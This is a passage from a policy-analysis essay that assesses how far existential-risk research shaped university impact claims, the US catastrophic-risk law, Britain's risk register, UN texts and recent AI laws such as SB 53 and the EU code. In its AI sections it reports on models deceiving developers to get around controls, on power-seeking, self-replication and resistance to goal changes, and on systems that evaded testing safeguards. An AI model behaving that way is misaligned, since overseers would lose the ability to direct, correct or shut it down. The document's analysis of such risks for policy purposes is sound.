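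Six of the submission's twelve items of evidence are testimonials. Five of these come from people at organisations that CSER had advised or worked with, including the two about the parliamentary group and the bill. Two more items are documents CSER wrote. Partners' testimony is useful because they often know things that no public record contains, but they had reasons to be generous, and Cambridge had an incentive to ask the people most likely to support its claims. Because the case study was written to win credit, readers shouldn't expect the university to have searched hard for rival explanations.

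REF grades can't establish whether CSER's research changed policy. According to the University of Cambridge, four of the six case studies in its philosophy submission received the top grade, but the REF publishes results only for the whole set, so it is unclear whether CSER's was one of the four. Even a top grade would mean only that the panel found the university's account convincing.

### Oxford's submission

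Oxford's own 2021 case study, *AI*, is mostly about the Future of Humanity Institute. It also includes media counts, such as the seven million people said to have encountered Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or related talks and coverage. But its policy claims are easier to check than Cambridge's, because many cite particular paragraphs in parliamentary reports. For instance, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a standing commission on AI after hearing from the institute's Owen Cotton-Barratt. That recommendation is still evidence of attention rather than policy change, since a committee can recommend something the government never does, and other witnesses may have asked for the same thing.

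Oxford's best evidence concerns a donor, Open Philanthropy, which had committed about $115 million since 2015 to reducing risks from advanced AI. In 2016 its chief executive publicly named *Superintelligence* as one of the reasons he had come to take those risks seriously. He was explaining his own decision, years before Oxford needed a testimonial, so his statement is much more credible than one written for the REF. It is good evidence that the research influenced philanthropy, though Open Philanthropy also funded the institute and might have come to the same view through other people.

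REF's *Results and submissions* lists 12.5 per cent of the impact component of Oxford's philosophy submission as "unclassified", equivalent to one of the eight case studies required for a submission of its size. A panel could give that grade if the research had made no distinct contribution or was not good enough, but the published results don't identify the case study or the reason.

Both universities listed *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* among their research, as the rules allow. In 2014 Oxford also claimed credit for inspiring the creation of CSER, and in 2021 CSER claimed credit for influencing newer organisations. Adding up the field's impact from these submissions would count some of the same work twice and include the field's own growth in its effect on the world.

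## What governments and the United Nations have adopted

Laws and UN declarations are easier to check than universities' accounts of their own influence, because anyone can read what they require. Since 2021 the United States, Britain and the United Nations have each adopted texts on catastrophic risk in general, rather than on a single danger such as climate change. The United States made the strongest formal commitment by passing a law.

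### An American law on global catastrophe

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defence bill. The Act, most of which is in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out humanity. This is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's definition, which also includes a permanent collapse or dictatorship. Its definition of global catastrophic risk is broader and covers anything that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide.

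The Act gives most of the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA):

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks and report to four committees of Congress | December 2023, then every ten years |
| Add an annex to each federal emergency plan, with a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe | None |
| Hold a national exercise to test the strategy | One year after adding the annex |
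| Recommend further preparations and powers to Congress | None |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise |

The annex, the most practical part, must cover basic needs such as food, water, shelter and sanitation. The U.S. Code requires it to be written for worse conditions than those in most emergency plans: several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments barely function, and the armed forces are too busy fighting to help much.

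But the annex has no deadline, and the deadlines for the exercise and the final report depend on it. If officials never write the annex, they will never miss either deadline.

The Act also provides little money and gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Act to have no effect on direct spending and did not estimate how much agencies would have to spend from their annual budgets to carry out the work.

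The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) describes an earlier, more ambitious version of the law. That version made the President responsible for the assessment and required the President to set up a committee drawn from across the government and to report on whether the government could keep running through each kind of catastrophe. Congress dropped the committee and the continuity report, and gave the President's remaining tasks to the Secretary.

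The Act's wording is fairly strong evidence that the field influenced it, because few people outside the field use its term "global catastrophic risk". The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs cites the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) for its list of dangers. It also cites a 2021 report by the National Intelligence Council, which advises the head of US intelligence and had itself begun to write about existential risk.

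The wording does not show that the law depended on the field. Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans by the time Portman and Peters introduced the bill, so Congress might have passed a similar law on pandemics or emergency planning without the researchers. Such a law seems much less likely to have covered supervolcanoes and asteroids alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### What RAND found

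The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for it. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter, announced the result on 31 October 2024, ten months after the department's report to Congress was due. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed published research on six dangers:

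| Danger | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Little data or rigorous modelling | Appears to be rising, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide hits roughly every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
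| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| Pandemics | No single estimate | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases | Rising |
| Supervolcanoes | A super-eruption roughly every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, unclear when, where and with what global effects | Steady or falling |

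The Act asked for expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues do not list this among their tasks, and their report includes a section on why they do not focus on probabilities. The figures in the table help to explain the choice, because a combined estimate would depend almost entirely on which estimate of nuclear war the team chose and how likely they thought such a war was to become a global catastrophe. Over 30 years, the chance of a super-eruption is about 1 in 500, and the chance of a 3-km asteroid impact is about 3 in a million. The chance of nuclear war over the same period is about 38 per cent, if it is 80 per cent per century and the danger is constant.

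Willis and colleagues also list ways to reduce each danger, such as pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. They found no credible way to prevent a super-eruption, so governments would have to rely on warnings, evacuation and replacement supplies. They mainly recommend more research, regular risk assessments and international cooperation. They advise governments to develop plans once the evidence about a risk is adequate, but also to adapt planning to uncertainties that research can't remove. The second piece of advice matters because the evidence is weakest for AI and engineered pandemics, and a government that waited for good evidence might act too late.

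The assessment cites Bostrom, Ord, Torres and the forecasting tournament. These citations are weak evidence of influence, because the team searched for literature by keyword and Congress had already chosen the field's terms. The team's reading of the law is better evidence. After discussing the field's disputes about what extinction means, the team chose to consider wellbeing and the stability of institutions as well as deaths. It also treated the collapse of civilisation as both a catastrophe and a possible route to extinction. Academic work on definitions therefore affected what a government-funded assessment covered, although RAND notes that the results don't necessarily reflect the department's official policy.

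### After the assessment

FEMA is responsible for much of what the Act requires, but its own future came into doubt. In January 2025, President Trump called for the agency's dissolution in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The Congressional Research Service also describes staff shortages, insufficient disaster funds and operational strain at the agency. In May 2026, a council that Trump set up to review FEMA made its final recommendations, which call for the states to do more.

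A White House executive order of March 2025 gave officials 90 days to write a national resilience strategy and 240 days to create a National Risk Register, according to BillTrack50's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. The White House also ordered a review of plans to keep the government running in an emergency, a subject that Congress had cut from the 2022 bill. The executive order calls for more efficient preparedness but is not a step towards carrying out the Act.

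The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) appeared in June, about a year late. It calls for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", but the Act requires officials to list even threats that "may have very low likelihood". The strategy doesn't mention the Act or the RAND assessment, and it describes the risk register as still to be implemented.

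Some of the strategy could still help in a global catastrophe. The White House wants households to keep basic supplies and states to build up stockpiles, and it reserves federal help for events that no state can manage alone. Its objection to speculative scenarios doesn't rule out preparing for pandemics or nuclear war, for which there is plenty of evidence. But the White House leaves these preparations mostly to states, companies and families, while the Act requires a strategy that works even if state governments have stopped functioning.

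National exercises have used smaller disasters than the Act describes. The 2024 scenario was a hurricane in Hawaii alongside cyberattacks in Guam. The current exercise, which began in April 2026 and runs into 2027, is about terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. FEMA doesn't publish the results of these exercises, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. Neither that summary nor the White House strategy mentions the annex. FEMA may have done more in private, but these documents contain no evidence that it has written or tested the annex.

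The law was adopted, but the RAND assessment is the only part that has clearly been carried out. The next assessment is due in December 2033 unless Congress changes the schedule.

### Britain's risk register

The British government promised a new resilience strategy in March 2021, in a review of its foreign and defence policy. Three sets of proposals followed that year. In June the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, which Toby Ord co-wrote. CSER researchers sent their advice to the Cabinet Office in September. In December a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* after an inquiry of about a year. Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, sat on the committee.

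All of these documents came after the promise of a strategy, so none of them can have prompted it. The government had also begun to treat catastrophic risks as a separate category before CSER submitted its advice. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) praise the government's consultation paper for doing so. They also welcome a speech at the United Nations that month in which the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord. The speech is evidence of attention at the highest level, but quoting Ord did not commit the government to any action.

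The proposals were specific enough to compare with what the government did:

| Proposal | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Appoint a chief risk officer with a dedicated office (*Future Proof* and the Lords committee) | Created a Head of Resilience within the Cabinet Office, under a resilience framework published in December 2022 |
| Look further ahead (all three) | Extended the period for assessing accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, and published a separate analysis of long-term risks in July 2025 |
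| Publish more of the secret national risk assessment (the Lords committee) | Released a much fuller National Risk Register in August 2023 |
| Make extreme risks an explicit priority (CSER) | Gave existential risk no category of its own in the register |
| Assess hazards together with exposure and vulnerability (CSER) | Considered some links between risks, but still scored them mainly as separate scenarios |

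Officials implemented several of these changes, at least in risk assessment. The government also promised Parliament an annual statement on resilience and gave the first in December 2023. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the changes, updated the register and published a new resilience plan. But these are policies rather than laws, so a future government could drop them without a vote in Parliament.

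Existential risk research was probably one of several causes of the longer time horizon and the greater openness, but it is harder to say how much credit it deserves. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the government's method of risk assessment at the Cabinet Office's request, also recommended changes. Ministers had seen the old system's faults during Covid-19, and the Lords committee heard from many witnesses outside the field.

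Requests that came mainly from the field, which are the clearest test of its influence, were less successful. Maas and colleagues wanted the strategy's opening vision to name existential risks. They also recommended citizens' assemblies on which risks to reduce, and more attention to how global injustice makes catastrophes worse. The government was much more willing to improve its existing process than to adopt the field's view of what the process was for.

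### From nuclear war to the Pact for the Future

Diplomats discussed threats to humanity long before existential risk studies existed. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, set up a commission to deal with atomic energy and called for the elimination of atomic weapons. In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, published a study of which existential hazards appear in the UN's digital library. Jehn and colleagues report that 69 per cent of the mentions concerned nuclear war and that other hazards appeared rarely or not at all.

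The field's literature has almost the opposite emphasis, with far more on AI than on nuclear war. The UN's interest in nuclear war can't be credited to the field, but the study provides a baseline for later comparison. If researchers repeated it today and found many more mentions of AI or engineered pandemics, that would at least be consistent with the field having influenced the UN.

The count measures how people at the UN talk about the end of humanity, not how much they work on each danger. The World Health Organization can prepare for pandemics for years without calling them an existential hazard, and climate change has had its own UN treaty since 1992.

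The field's most direct route into a UN text was the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). In 2023, UNDRR and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, published *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note on hazards that can escalate into global catastrophes. It covers familiar dangers such as nuclear winter and deadly pandemics, as well as antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms, which rarely appear in books on existential risk.

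The field influenced the note directly, because its researchers helped to produce it. Sundaram and Mani wrote their review of existential risk to inform the note, at the request of the two organisations. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit that works with the UN, collaborated on the note and paid for its literature review and survey of experts. This shows that researchers had access and that UN officials wanted their help. It is weaker evidence that the UN would have spent its own money on the subject. The note gives governments information but imposes no duties on them.

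Texts of this kind can also make official interest look more widespread than it is. Willis and colleagues cite another UNDRR publication as an example of how policy institutions think about existential risk, but its first author, Maxime Stauffer, works at the Simon Institute. A reader who treated RAND and the UN as independent evidence of official interest would count some of the same people's work twice.

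The UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future at a summit in New York in September 2024. The Pact mentions existential risks and calls for countries to work together on long-term dangers. Governments negotiated the text, which makes it a larger achievement than a briefing note. But it isn't a treaty, and countries face no penalty for ignoring it.

One of the Pact's most relevant proposals is for "emergency platforms", through which the Secretary-General would bring governments and other organisations together after a shock that affects much of the world. The Pact asks the Secretary-General to work out how these would operate. It creates no permanent body to run them and gives the UN no power over its members. In July 2025 Jehn and colleagues judged that much of the Pact was still at the planning stage and that little had been meaningfully implemented. Governments plan to review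 progress at a meeting in 2028.

The Pact counts as adoption only in a weak sense, because its promises on existential risk are too general for anyone to say whether a country has broken them. Researchers had pressed for such language, but Sundaram and Mani point out that Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine had also made officials more interested in global shocks. Politicians' use of the phrase "existential risk" is weak evidence of the field's influence, because they now apply it to many things.

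### New Zealand and Canada

New Zealand is a useful comparison because it has a few very active researchers and its government has a particular reason to consider their work. As an island country that exports food, it might survive a nuclear winter better than most countries if it could keep its farms running. Boyd and Wilson have studied this possibility and have published proposals for governing catastrophic risks in the New Zealand journal *Policy Quarterly*.

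In a 2020 paper with the epidemiologist Michael Baker, Boyd and Wilson also argued that some pandemics and biological attacks would justify an island nation closing its borders. In March 2020 New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners because of Covid-19. Baker was advising the health ministry at the time and pushed publicly for eliminating the virus.

New Zealand's border closure shows the highest level of impact in any of these cases, because the government carried out a drastic measure that the researchers had studied in advance. Their influence is plausible, but Australia closed its border at almost the same time, and dozens of other countries imposed restrictions. The researchers may have had more influence on how long New Zealand kept its border closed, and on its decision to aim for elimination, than on the closure itself.

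They have had less obvious success with slower problems. In 2023 Boyd and colleagues published a study of how a catastrophe that cut off imported fuel would affect New Zealand's farms. The country's only oil refinery had stopped refining the year before, which left the country dependent on imported refined fuel. The study came too late to affect that decision, which the refinery's owner made for commercial reasons. But the case shows how a sensible business decision can make a country more vulnerable to a danger that nobody in particular is responsible for.

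Canada's government has considered existential risk but has not adopted a measure on it. In May 2023 its foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, published a short article, *Global existential risks*, which credits "a handful of influential thinkers and organizations" with making the subject prominent. The article discusses how governments should divide limited money and attention among threats with different probabilities and timescales, but doesn't offer an answer.

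The article is more interesting as evidence of the field's reputation. Policy Horizons Canada warned that controversies about some of the field's leading figures and donors could reduce its influence, and linked to news reports about Bostrom's racist email and the collapse of FTX. It also said that some people found "global polycrisis", meaning several crises that make each other worse, a more compelling idea.

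### Why so little has followed

Jehn and colleagues give several reasons why governments have been slow to use this research. The simplest is that catastrophic risks rarely seem as urgent as everyday problems. The American exercises fit this explanation, since hurricanes and cyberattacks happen often. New Zealand's border closure fits it too, because the government acted once a pandemic was spreading.

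Another reason, which Jehn and colleagues take from Boyd and Wilson, is that the charts governments use to compare risks can hide how bad the worst ones are. Britain's register, for example, scores likelihood and impact from one to five, and any event that kills more than 1,000 people in the country gets the top score for deaths. An accident that killed 1,100 people would therefore get the same score for deaths as a famine that killed 10 million.

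Suppose the accident has a 20 per cent chance of happening in the next five years, and the famine would follow a super-eruption, which RAND estimates has about a 0.03 per cent chance over the same period. The accident would score four out of five for likelihood and the famine only one, so the accident would look like the greater risk. But the expected number of deaths is 220 for the accident and about 3,400 for the famine. Officials who relied on the chart alone would rank the two wrongly, even if they had read all the research and believed it.

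Jehn and colleagues also blame uncertainty, which makes catastrophic risks hard for officials to deal with. The White House's dismissal of speculative scenarios supports this. Yet the most useful part of the American law, the strategy for civilians, doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. It assumes that a catastrophe has already happened, and a plan to distribute food without electricity would help after a solar storm, a war or a large cyberattack. Uncertainty may explain why officials don't want to write the strategy, but they can write it anyway.

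Some of the other explanations fit the American case less well. Jehn and colleagues say that governments lack a standard way to assess these risks and that most agencies deal with particular hazards. But the United States now has a single assessment covering six dangers, and FEMA was already responsible for all kinds of disasters. Neither was enough to get the strategy written in public view. This also counts against the suggestion that the field should publish regular reports like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although after two years it may be too soon to judge.

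Jehn and colleagues also point out that many countries lack experts because so much of the research comes from the United States and Britain. This concentration may explain why those two countries acted early, but not why the American effort stalled. New Zealand's experience suggests that a few determined researchers are enough to start a serious debate in a country. Jehn and colleagues also worry that the field's focus on AI leaves other risks neglected. The American law and the RAND assessment covered asteroids and volcanoes as separate risks alongside AI, so this was not the problem in Washington.

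These explanations mostly concern the nature of the risks and the state of the research, but the American case also points to more ordinary obstacles. The law had no dedicated money and no deadline for its most important task. Its main sponsor, Portman, retired from the Senate within weeks of its passage. Two years later, a new president wanted to break up one of the agencies responsible for it. British officials had an easier job because they were improving a register that they already had to produce and that ministers of both main parties wanted to keep.

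Researchers who want a law carried out may therefore need to consider budgets and deadlines as carefully as the definition of catastrophe. Congress could remove one obstacle by amending one section of the Act to set a deadline for the strategy. It would also have to fund the work, and FEMA would need enough staff to do it.

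## How far the research shaped AI policy

AI is the largest topic in the field's literature, and AI rules contain more of the field's ideas than any other kind of policy. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has a law and a code of practice, and world leaders issued several appeals in autumn 2026. The main texts differ greatly in what they require:

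| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | What it doesn't require |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The largest developers publish and follow a safety framework, and developers report serious incidents | That a model meet any safety standard before release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with a new state office in charge | The same |
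| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the default way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Signatories assess and reduce four named risks, among others | That a company sign it |
| Paris Call | Signed on 9 November 2026 and open to new signatories | None that anyone can enforce | Deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk |
| UN Secretary-General's request | Made on 23 November 2026 | None | That governments even hold talks |

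Researchers could have influenced these texts through their concepts, through the people who drafted them or campaigned for them, and through public warnings.

### Catastrophic risk in American law

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

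California's legislators adopted the field's term but applied it to much smaller events. Their threshold is 200 times lower for deaths, and ten times lower for damage, than the figures Bostrom and Cirkovic considered too small for a global catastrophe. The legislators had good reason to set it lower, since a court can establish that 51 people died but not that humanity has lost its potential.

The scenarios are better evidence of influence than the word. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. AI safety researchers described this danger long before any system could pose it, and a legislator who knew only about problems like biased hiring software would probably not have thought of it. By 2025, though, AI companies had seen models behave this way in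 experiments, so the drafters could also have learned of it from those companies.

Before passing the bill, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Under the loss-of-control heading, a company must report only incidents that cause death or injury. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies with the strictest duties, which earn more than $500 million a year.

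New York's law is weak additional evidence because, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, it uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires identical safety frameworks. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The laws also changed company practice less than they might seem to, because several leading companies had already published safety frameworks. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, drawing on ideas from the evaluation group now called METR. Any credit the field deserves for the frameworks is largely for persuading companies to write them before any state required it.

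Federal action could still override both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A later bipartisan proposal from two House members would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development, but it would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The concept of catastrophic risk has therefore spread to lawmakers who want to override the state laws that use it.

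### Loss of control in the European code

The EU code has the clearest traces of the research. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

A European regulatory document defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power and resist such changes, because gaining resources and protecting its goal would both help to achieve it. Without that line of research, it would be hard to explain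 how the list got into the document.

The code is voluntary, but it is the "default and straightforward means" of showing compliance with the AI Act, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet the Act's duties and show in another way that it does. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, those duties entered into force in August 2025 and apply from August 2026, with transitional arrangements.

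The EU's AI Act shows how research and events can combine to shape policy. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute and other groups had proposed some before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but negotiators agreed on strict duties for the most capable models only after ChatGPT's popularity made the issue urgent.

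### Who wrote the rules

Some of the field's researchers helped to write the European rules. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists as a vice-chair Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was formerly part of the Future of Humanity Institute. Another vice-chair, Marta Ziosi, later co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53. Drafting the rules is much stronger evidence of influence than making a written submission. But the drafters had to deal with comments from hundreds of companies, charities and academics, and the Commission decided whether to endorse the result.

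In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to develop it and campaigning for it. The California Legislature lists three sponsors for SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and his doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future influenced many longtermists.

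Safety advocates kept the subject alive, but people outside the field, who had other concerns, had at least as much effect on the version of SB 53 that became law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's report emphasised transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener then amended SB 53 to incorporate its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

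### The argument about funded networks

Critics see the same connections as a problem. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In December, *Politico* reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. He was also the first director of CSET, which began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

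The critics argue that one donor's priorities can crowd out those of people with less money, such as workers whom an algorithm has treated unfairly. They also see a conflict of interest, because strict licensing rules could protect AI companies with ties to the donor from smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of Open Philanthropy's co-founders is married to the president of Anthropic. An official who gets similar advice from a fellow, a think tank and a university centre may not realise that one donor funds all three.

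Defenders reply that fellows take direction from the offices that host them, and that Congress badly needs people who understand AI. Privately funded fellowships are also an old practice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and technology companies including Microsoft and Google have helped pay for some of its AI fellows. Opponents of regulation are also well funded. In 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation.

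Later events don't fit the claim that the network captured Washington. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The successes came in the states, where the network was small. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) cites an estimate that only 15 full-time-equivalent staff work on AI safety legislation in California.

Even so, California defines a frontier model using the threshold in Biden's order, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A funded network can apparently influence the details of later laws even after the policy it worked on has ended.

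The critics' strongest point is about openness over funding, and it doesn't depend on how much the network achieved. If fellows and think tanks disclosed their funding whenever they gave advice, officials could judge the advice with that in mind.

### From the extinction statement to Barbados

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament.

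Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park followed in November 2023, but the government's interest predated the statement. Six days before it appeared, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies, and Downing Street's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The executives are a more likely immediate cause of the government's interest, although some of them had taken their concerns from the research.

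Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that the Bletchley summit produced a declaration, an agreement on testing companies' models before release, and plans for an expert panel like the one on climate change. Firstpost's *What is the Bletchley Declaration* notes that the declaration contained no firm commitments. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, has been more durable. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had earlier helped build the AI governance team at the Future of Humanity Institute.

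Interest in catastrophe then faded. By February 2026 the summit series had become the AI Impact Summit. In New Delhi, 86 countries signed a statement without concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*.

In September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which had 22 signatories, mostly presidents and prime ministers. They asked for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI.

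The Paris Call followed on 9 November. In *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, signatories name loss of control as a risk to reduce, and developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control. The other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires little in countries without such standards.

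The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories.

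That day, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to "begin discussions" on a shared framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to finish it within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A Secretary-General can't oblige governments to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

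Governments can be slow to act on such requests. In September 2025 an earlier appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by scientists and public figures, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Five weeks before that deadline, Guterres was still asking them to start talks.

### What else could explain the rules

Rapid progress in AI best explains when governments acted. They did little about catastrophic risks from AI in the eight years after *Superintelligence* came out, but within a year of ChatGPT's release Biden had signed his executive order on AI and Sunak had held his AI safety summit. Progress explains less well why they focused on loss of control, since ChatGPT's visible problems were false answers, cheating at school and the use of copyrighted work. Someone had to supply the argument that led from these problems to loss of control, and existential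 risk researchers had been making it for years.

Incidents are a stronger rival explanation for the 2026 texts. The leaders who signed the September call cited, among their reasons, that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real systems. In Barbados, Guterres also pointed to cyberattacks. Officials could learn from such events that control could fail, without reading Bostrom. The code of July 2025 and SB 53 are therefore better evidence of the field's influence than the later declarations, even though the declarations sound more alarmed.

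Companies lobbied in both directions. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that technology companies and other interested parties led New York's governor to soften the RAISE Act. These cases suggest that lobbying influenced the strictness of the rules more than their subject matter.

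Some companies have since asked for stricter rules. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government power to block the training or release of models (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford the costs but small ones could not. That worry is reasonable for mandatory audits but applies much less to SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. The industry is also divided, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to develop AI as fast as possible, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

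Public opinion is the weakest explanation for what these laws cover. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. If voters had chosen the subject of SB 53, they would probably have picked one of those topics. Public unease may still have made it easier for politicians to vote for any AI law.

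### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

A common objection to the field's influence on AI policy is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a philosophical analysis of this and other arguments.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

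Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, regardless of which headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

The experiments are large and directly test the claim that individuals have a fixed supply of worry. But people answered soon after reading a few headlines, not after years of news coverage. Legislatures also differ from readers in having a limited number of hearings, staff and votes. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

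Laws from the same period give little support to the simple claim that concern about existential risk keeps lawmakers from addressing present harms. Two weeks after signing SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks, Governor Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide. The EU's AI Act covers hiring and credit scoring as well as loss of control. These examples don't rule out a subtler effect, such as a regulator hiring a specialist in biological weapons instead of one in discrimination. Researchers could look for such effects by comparing regulators' budgets, staff and investigations before and after 2023.

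## Whether the research has made catastrophe less likely

Laws, declarations and emergency plans matter for existential risk only if they make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. The absence of such a catastrophe in the few decades since the research began is almost no evidence that the research has helped, even if it has been a great success.

### What twenty safe years show

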